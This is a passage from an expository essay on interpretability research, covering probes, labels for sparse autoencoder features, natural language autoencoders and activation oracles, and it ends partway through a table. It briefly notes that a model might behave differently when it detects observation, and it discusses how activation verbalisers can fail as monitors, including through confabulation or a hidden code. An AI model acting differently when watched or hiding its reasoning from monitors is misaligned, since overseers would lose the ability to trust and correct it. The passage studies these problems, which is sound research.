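- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent $Z$ on some input.

A probe tests for information. If $L$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss on new inputs, then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L,$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations and $I(Z;h)$ is the amount by which the activations reduce it. If half the sentences have singular subjects, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. A bad probe guarantees very little, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

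To test for use, the researcher edits the activations so as to remove the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding requires the edit $a$ to make probes less certain, so that

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

for every successful probe $g$ that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read the property. Deleting one probe direction may fall well short of this, as with the maze variables that Rodrigues and Kang could read along several nearly perpendicular directions.

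The edit should also leave everything else in the activations alone, which is just as hard. In Harding's example, BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" or "wave". BERT may need information about which nouns are singular and about the sentence's structure. If an edit meant to remove only the information about nouns also damages the information about structure, a worse answer doesn't show which of the two BERT was using.

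The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain failures. In another of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if activations can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect when it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. An experimenter could test the suggestion by editing the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether BERT classifies the sentence as grammatical.

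Philosophers disagree about whether this last criterion is needed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that on Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing were just carrying this kind of information, misrepresentation would be impossible, so an account that allows for error needs a looser notion of information or something more. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, argues that a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call the criterion redundant for their purpose of deciding when a model has beliefs.

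The criterion that a feature must be able to misrepresent its concept seems worth keeping for judging labels. Suppose a feature is active on pictures of cows and of horses at dusk. If we don't require that error be possible, we can always say that the feature represents "cow or horse at dusk" and that its activity on horses is not an error. A label adjusted in this way only records when the feature was active.

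Harding offers the criteria as building blocks that different theories can use in different ways, and she doesn't claim to have settled what representation is. She treats representation as relative to a task that the researcher chooses, so a feature could represent a property for one task and not for another.

### Concepts that coincide on every tested input

Suppose two properties $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have the same value on every input in the task. Any probe for one is also a probe for the other, with the same loss. An edit that makes the probes for $Z_1$ less certain does the same for $Z_2$, and its effect on the output is the same whichever property we consider. The activations can therefore pass the tests for information and use without giving any reason to prefer $Z_1$ to $Z_2$. This is the indeterminacy problem, and the small network with inputs $a$ and $b$ had it until the input (1, 0)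 gave the two candidate properties different values.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the problem for research on whether language models represent truth. In a typical experiment, the researcher trains a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". If the probe succeeds, the model may be tracking truth. But sorting the statements by whether they are reasonable, common knowledge, or widely believed by experts would produce nearly the same labels.

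Research on truth directions has resolved one ambiguity of this kind. As Friedman and Duede recount, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues then proposed that models have two relevant directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that is sensitive to whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

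A little algebra shows how this can mislead a probe. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose one direction carries $t$, the other carries the product $tp$, and the probe's score is a mixture of the two:

$$\text{score} = \alpha t + \beta tp = \begin{cases} (\alpha + \beta)\,t & \text{on affirmative statements} \\ (\alpha - \beta)\,t & \text{on negated statements.} \end{cases}$$

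With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the score is $3t$ on affirmative statements and $-t$ on negated ones, so the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated statement wrong. Affirmative statements alone determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta$, so no number of them would reveal the problem, but a few negated statements would.

Other rival interpretations are harder to rule out. Researchers label statements as true based on what informed people believe, so truth and current expert opinion coincide in almost any dataset they could label. Statements that experts once accepted but now reject would distinguish truth from past expert opinion, but not from current opinion.

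Thinking of the right candidate also takes some luck or insight. Friedman and Duede mention a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes of it gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Ordinary games are enough to distinguish these descriptions, because the color that counts as "mine" changes with every move, but a probe tests only the description that somebody chose.

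### How automated labelling works

A large dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied a typical version of this procedure to sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model.

1. They picked 200 dictionary entries at random, leaving out any that were almost never active, and collected up to 15 of the passages that activated each one most strongly.
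2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the passages for an entry and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. For each entry they assembled 100 test passages. Fifty activated it at varying strengths, and the other fifty were random passages that did not.
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini model read only the description and predicted which test passages activated the entry. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

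The score treats the label as a prediction of when the entry is active. A high score is good evidence that the label is related to that activity, but it is a weaker test of the prediction than one might think. Scoring also involves no intervention, so it cannot show whether the network uses the entry.

Random passages are easy to rule out, so a label that is far too broad can still score well on them. Suppose an entry is active only on mentions of Paris, but its label is "European capitals". If one random passage in 200 mentions another European capital, the fifty inactive passages will contain 0.25 such mentions on average, which lowers the label's score by only a quarter of a percentage point. A fairer test would include passages about Madrid and Rome.

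A test split evenly between active and inactive passages also doesn't show how many false alarms a label would produce in ordinary text. A label that catches every active passage but wrongly predicts activity on one inactive passage in ten scores 0.95 on the balanced test. If the entry is active on one passage in a thousand, that label will produce about a hundred false alarms for every correct prediction of activity.

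Looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most can also miss part of what it responds to. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this in image classifiers. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a positive input from something else. They built a small network whose output is rightward motion minus leftward motion. The clips that activate it most show only rightward motion, so "rightward motion" is the obvious label, but the output drops when something in the clip also moves left. Looking at more of the top clips wouldn't reveal this, because they contain no leftward motion. Hesse and colleagues revealed the effect of leftward motion by looking for the inputs that minimise the activation.

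Labels can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a given neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but sentences from a different dataset suggested a different concept for the same neuron. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A labelling score computed on the dataset that supplied the examples would not reveal the problem.

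### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

If high scores showed that an autoencoder had found concepts the network learned, they should collapse when the network hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 entries for every number in the activation vector, and only 32 entries could be active at once. They compared several versions of each model:

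- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix, in one version with new embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) and in another with the trained ones;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

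For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 entries and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label them. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

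In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomised versions scored worse in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The metric can therefore sometimes detect training, but it failed to do so in the largest model, which is the closest in size to the models people most want to understand.

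One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose the input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list, mostly zeros, of what occurs in the text, and each column of $D$ is the direction for one item. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed but the list $z$ hasn't, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

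The labels for the random networks may well be accurate as predictions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. If $q_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total, the spread is the entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$, which is 0 bits for an entry that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models. It tended to be lower in randomised models and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their entries mostly tracked one token or a few. "The word Tuesday" would be a good label for such an entry. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score doesn't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.

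The random network carries information about the word "Tuesday", so it meets Harding's information criterion. But it fails the use criterion, because it predicts the next token very poorly with or without the autoencoder, which leaves no success at that task for the information to explain.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one baseline, they forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The baseline's feature labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. On a causal editing test, the baseline scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.72. In this test, the researchers transfer entries from the autoencoder's representation of "Tokyo" to that of "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French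 as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

These results are less damning than they sound, because the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Its similarity to $u$ is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training.

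The labelling score depends on when entries are active, which the encoder determines. This baseline still trained the encoder, so a version with the encoder frozen at random values is a more relevant comparison. Only about 30 per cent of the entries in that version scored above 0.7. Training therefore improves labels, but a single entry with a good score could still have come from a random encoder.

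Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. One recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, but the other three each recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. Someone labelling the directions those three learned would probably spend most of their time on ones that played no part in producing the data.

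### Adding causal evidence to a label

Several groups have tried to base labels on more than activating passages. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work with transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a whole MLP layer. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

$$\text{activation} \times (d \cdot e),$$

where $d$ is the direction the earlier feature writes to and $e$ is the direction the later feature reads from. Only the activation depends on the input. The product $d \cdot e$ is fixed by the weights.

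Their first method, WeightLens, uses the fixed part. It compares the direction a feature reads from with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, keeps the tokens that match unusually well, and adds candidates from strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model and discards any token that doesn't activate the feature. This can reveal triggers that are absent from the dataset, but it only works for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

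For features that depend on context, CircuitLens calculates how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head. It hides the tokens that contributed little and gives the rest to the labelling model. It also marks the output tokens that the feature helped to produce.

Circuit evidence can rule out concepts that fit the activations. If a feature is active on French recipes and the contributing tokens are all French function words, "cooking" is a poor label. Effects on outputs can also favor one label over another, for example if a feature active on French questions raises the probability of French words rather than words that begin an answer. But the contributing tokens and affected outputs are finite sets of examples. Circuit evidence can't distinguish between concepts that fit all of them, so it can narrow the possibilities without determining which concept the feature stands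 for.

A feature's effects can also fail to match its label. In the preprint *From Correlation to Cause*, independent researcher Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that responded strongly to particular names. The model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in log-odds between the two names, averaged 3.73, and ablating one of these features lowered it by 0.7. Yet with fifteen such features ablated together, the model still answered 98 per cent of the test prompts correctly.

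More selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If that figure is based on only the fifteen features, its 95 per cent interval is roughly −0.83 to −0.07, so the trend is uncertain. When Munigety changed the wording, names or other content of the prompts, the effects of ablation shrank substantially even where the features were active in the same pattern as before, so the labels still predicted the features' activity but had become a poor guide to their effects.

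### Beliefs, desires and the need for behaviour

Some researchers hope to go beyond single concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues for interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or giving some probability to the proposition that it is hot outside. Showing that a system has such an attitude requires identifying the role the state plays as well as its content, because believing that it is hot and wanting it to be hot have the same content but differ in their roles.

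Friedman and Duede describe the usual way of testing whether an internal state is an attitude such as a belief or a desire. The researcher lists the features that define the attitude, looks for an internal state that has them, and concludes that the state is that attitude if it matches only that list. For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein require the states to be mostly true where one would expect the system to be right, cohere with each other, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does.

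Friedman and Duede object that other attitudes can pass the same tests. Their main example is acceptance, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, occur across many subjects and have to be fairly consistent with each other. But an acceptance changes with what is at stake, while a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another. A probe that predicts "true" or "false" for a fixed list of statements doesn't test for this difference.

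They conclude that researchers have to start from behaviour in many different contexts, citing a precedent from neuroscience. Electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another, and scientists had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They had to watch the fish hunt to realise that such signals were a form of communication, whereas prey produced signals over a small area. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. For language models, the equivalent would be to vary the prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and to look for tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the supposed state.

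The best reply is that researchers can vary the context and still use internal evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that behavioural evidence about language models is limited, while researchers have "perfect internal access" to them. A researcher could raise the stakes, change the evidence and track the same direction in the activations. If the direction changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would favour belief over acceptance. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a model could give the same answers because it believes them or because they are what a questioner expects. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models' reports about themselves are often misleading, and that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

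Their argument succeeds against conclusions drawn from one probe and one set of statements. It doesn't show that behaviour should come first, because they call for a wide range of contexts, and researchers can observe both outputs and activations in all of them. Behaviour is still indispensable, because Harding's use criterion already refers to how well the system performs, and it would be odd to call a state a belief if it made no difference to any output.

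An experiment by Geng and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede cite as an example, supports this more modest reading. Language models read or argued about a topic and afterwards changed both their stated opinions and their choices. This finding could help someone decide how much to trust a model after a long conversation. But it doesn't show whether the models had changed their beliefs or what they accepted, and Friedman and Duede say the result can be stated without attributing beliefs to the models.

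### What a feature can do under any name

The effect of steering with a feature depends on its direction $v$, the steering strength and the inputs, so renaming $v$ from "honesty" to "entry 4217" changes nothing in the calculation. A team can also use the feature to predict when a model will make a mistake, and report how often the prediction is right, without saying what the feature is about.

Munigety works through a case of this kind, in which features serve as an alarm for errors in a system that drafts replies to customers. If $\pi$ is the share of replies that contain an error, $m$ the share of errors the alarm misses and $f$ the share of correct replies it flags, then the expected cost per 1,000 replies is

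$$1000\,\big[\,\pi\,m\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,f\,c_{\text{false}}\,\big].$$

He assumes that 2 per cent of replies contain an error, that a missed error costs \$50 and that a false alarm costs \$0.42. Under these assumptions, the best setting he found costs \$8.96, compared with \$1,000 for having no alarm and about \$412 for flagging every reply, which is the more demanding comparison. None of the quantities in the formula depends on what the features mean.

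The team gives up a reason to expect the alarm to work on unfamiliar text. If they knew that an entry represented honesty, they could make an educated guess about how it would behave in a legal contract or a love letter. Without that knowledge, they have to measure $m$ and $f$ again for each new kind of text.

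## What a written description of an activation establishes

An automated label sums up a dictionary entry in a few words, whereas an activation verbaliser writes several sentences about a single activation vector. Those sentences make many claims, and a reader has to decide which to believe. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so verbalisers are hard to train on correct descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoid this problem by rewarding the verbaliser for text from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

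### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it represents an activation as English text instead of a list of dictionary entries.

1. The researchers run the target model on some text and take the activation $h$ at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They rescale it to length one.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers put $h$, multiplied by a constant, where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a text $z$ of four or five short passages.
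3. The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ without seeing $h$, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its last activation into a guess, $\hat h$.
4. The researchers compute the error $\|h - \hat h\|_2^2$ and update both models to reduce it. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the error only through the text it happens to sample, so they train it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

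Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30 per cent of what the average alone would give, and the score doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the model's behaviour.

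Minimising the error does not require $z$ to be readable, or even related to the content of $h$. Readability comes from two additions. The first is a warm start. Training went badly when the verbaliser and reconstructor started as exact copies of the target model, because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So the researchers cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final value, even though Claude wrote the summaries from the passages without seeing any activations.

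The second addition is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. In simplified form, the verbaliser maximises

$$-\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{now}} \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}\big),$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ is its distribution over texts after the warm start, $p_{\text{now}}$ is its current distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE went up.

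A subtler failure would be a private code, in which the text looks like English but the reconstructor relies on something other than its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor mostly uses information a human reader would also find in the text.

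### Confabulated details

A readable description of an activation can still be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations and report that they occur "at a substantial rate". They had another model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the passage.

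The researchers aren't sure what causes confabulation. Its rate stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so they think it less likely that this stage of training directly encourages false claims. They also point out that a verbaliser is a full language model and could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which a probe or a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do.

These measurements all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. People mostly want a verbaliser for its claims about the model's processing, such as what the model is planning or whether it suspects a test. The error rate on those claims is unknown, and there is no reason to expect it to match the rate for claims about the input.

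### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The reconstruction score depends on a text only through the vector that the reconstructor produces from it.
2. To produce the right vector, the text has to pick out the right activation. It doesn't have to state correctly what that activation does.
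3. A false statement about what the activation does can leave the vector where it was, or move it no further from the target than a true statement would.
4. A description is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the description gives it.
5. So a text can score well without being faithful, and the score can't establish faithfulness.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a description in two parts. The first, which they call an identifying clause, says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second, a characterising clause, adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identifying clause. If so, deleting the characterising clause, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

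The argument is valid, and its first two steps follow from how the training works. The third is a claim about what can happen, supported by idealised examples. How often it happens is an empirical question. If false characterising clauses usually pushed the reconstruction away from the target, the score would still be useful evidence that a description is true, though not proof.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage did more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor is responding to how close a claim is to the passage's content. True claims tend to be close, related false claims a bit further away, and unrelated ones further still. Both sides can be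 right, since a score that rewards closeness will also tend to favour true claims. But the effect is weak. The trends are noisy for individual texts, and more training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, although one would expect it to if the objective penalised them much. Every deleted claim was also about the input, so the experiment didn't test any characterising clauses.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

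A better way to test a description is to use it to predict the effect of an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and a rhyme. This suggested that the model had already planned the couplet's last word.

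The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the overall success rate at roughly 50 per cent because many completions were partly incoherent.

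The result supports a claim of functional influence, because adding this vector at this token and layer changes how the couplet ends. The researchers found the vector by editing words in a description, and this would be unlikely to work if the descriptions were unrelated to how the model uses its activations.

The steering experiment is weaker evidence that the activation contained a plan to rhyme. The word "mouse" appears many times in the edited text, so the vector may just make "mouse" more likely anywhere in the line, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. One steered completion contained the phrase "a mouse in a house of a cat", where "mouse" is not at the end. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the steering broke the rhyme scheme that the plan was supposed to serve. A matched control would be an edit that mentions a mouse but doesn't suggest that the line will end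 with "mouse". If that edit worked equally well, the experiment would not support calling what the activation contained a "plan".

The size of the edit matters too. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the added vector is half as long as the activation, however small the difference between the two reconstructions was. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, rescaled only to the activation's usual length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. Perhaps the plan in Opus 4.6 is at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction loses too much information.

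A second experiment avoids the problem of the repeated word. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and it never gave a non-numeric answer. The edit didn't insert any odd numbers, so the change from even to odd follows from what the edited text means. Šekrst and Geld's example of a good test works the same way. They describe how Lindsey and colleagues replaced a feature for Texas with one for California while Claude Haiku 3.5 was working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

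Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the text captures a belief upstream of the choice. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, on which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. Steering with one edit would look the same in each case, so it can't solve the indeterminacy problem. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

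### Telling a true description from a similar false one

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the difference between identifying and describing an activation measurable by defining two tasks. Identification means telling the description of one activation from descriptions of other activations, while discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false description of the same one. The training objective compares each reconstruction with one target and does not require a text to rule anything out, so Denamganaï predicted success at identification and failure at discrimination.

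The experiment used a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, and activations from real conversations with chatbots. It scored a description $c$ of an activation $h$ by how closely the reconstruction points in the direction of $h$:

$$s(c;h) = \cos\big(\mathrm{AR}(c),\,h\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Each verbaliser text $c_0$ then competed with up to eight rivals $c_1,\dots,c_K$, and its result was the share of rivals it beat,

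$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[s(c_0;h) > s(c_k;h)\big],$$

which is 0.5 on average for a score that carries no information.

The verbaliser's text won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. In a second test, another model changed one claim in the text, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance, and left almost every other word as it was. The original beat the altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations, so the 95 per cent interval includes chance.

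A little geometry explains the poor result. The reconstruction of an original text is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Treating these small angles as lengths in a plane, the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

The measured increase for rivals with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees. Substituting the description of a different activation added almost 24 degrees, and a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78. The score therefore penalised the paraphrase about thirty times as much as a false claim.

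Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain much of why the rivals lost. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite whole descriptions without changing their meaning, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1 per cent as far as a description of another activation would. The results also hint at sensitivity to truth. The original beat the deliberately false rivals a little more often than it beat rivals with a mechanically substituted word, which needn't make any claim false. Against the latter, it won between 48 and 51 per cent of the time.

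The study assumes that the verbaliser's original text is true, which is doubtful given how often verbalisers confabulate. If a claim was already false before it was edited, the comparison is between two false claims, and the success rate should be about 50 per cent. Suppose this happened in a share $q$ of cases, and the success rate in the rest was $p$. Then $0.602 = (1-q)\,p + 0.5\,q$. With $q = 0.3$, $p$ is about 0.65, and with $q = 0.5$ it is about 0.70. So the true rate of discrimination could well be higher than 60 per cent, though still far below the perfect score for identification.

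Denamganaï also presents the result as an upper bound on what a human monitor could get from the text, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and the score uses the real activation. This doesn't follow for the study's comparisons, because a person who had read the verbaliser's text would easily see that it mentions trademarks and would pick the account that agrees with it. The experiment measures whether the reconstruction score favours true claims over similar false ones, and for this one autoencoder it barely does. It tested only claims about the conversation, so it too leaves claims about the model's processing untested.

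### Where a verbaliser's knowledge comes from

Some verbalisers answer questions. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how a typical one receives its input. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation $r_k$ at placeholder $k$ becomes

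$$r_k + \|r_k\|\,\frac{h_k}{\|h_k\|},$$

where $h_k$ is an activation from the target model. Only the direction of $h_k$ enters, scaled to the length of $r_k$. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

A correct answer could come from something the target model inferred, from input text preserved in the activations, or from the oracle's own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. They define privileged information as information that someone could get from the model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. They tested two older methods and no natural language autoencoders. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training.

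They first looked at a benchmark used in earlier studies, with questions such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline each answered 64 per cent correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38 per cent. With a second model, Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both. They also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text did about as well as LIT on most question types. So we can't tell from a good score on this benchmark whether the verbalisers learned anything from the target model.

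Their next test gave the target model knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, with details such as a home country and a favourite food. When the details fitted stereotypes about the person's name, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3 per cent, even though the target had trained on the shuffled biographies. The verbalisers' answers matched the original, stereotypical details more often than the ones the target had learned. When the countries and foods were also invented, both methods scored zero on every question.

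The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the verbaliser would have had to produce words it had not seen before. It is also unclear how much information the activations contained. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on the target's activations got only 18 to 38 per cent right. The shuffled biographies are better evidence, because they use ordinary words and the errors tend towards what the verbaliser would have predicted anyway.

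Finally, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by training the verbaliser, but not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful reading of the target should have produced none of these facts, but LIT gave the invented answers 12 to 45 per cent of the time. With so few possible answers, the lower figures could come from guessing. The highest figure, for favourite foods, is hard to explain that way unless one food was very common in the data. It suggests that the verbaliser took a name from the activations and the rest from its own training.

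Oracles did better when Torrielli and colleagues tested them on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received activations from a prompt such as "Hint me" and had to name the word. There were twenty possible words, and the rest of the oracle's input was the same for all of them, so without the activations it could not have been right more than 5 per cent of the time. Four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples, named the word in 22 to 43 per cent of them. The activations must have supplied information about the word that wasn't in the prompt. Unlike the invented countries, the secret words were ordinary ones that the oracles had already learned, which may be why they could identify them.

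### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

An oracle that is right a third of the time would still be useful if there were some sign of when it was right. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score. They measured how well calibrated each score is, meaning whether, for instance, answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They also measured how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means no separation. The table gives the area under the curve for three of the methods.

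| Oracle | Right in free text | Right when choosing among 20 words | Separation: number the oracle writes | Separation: agreement among 20 samples | Separation: scoring the 20 words |
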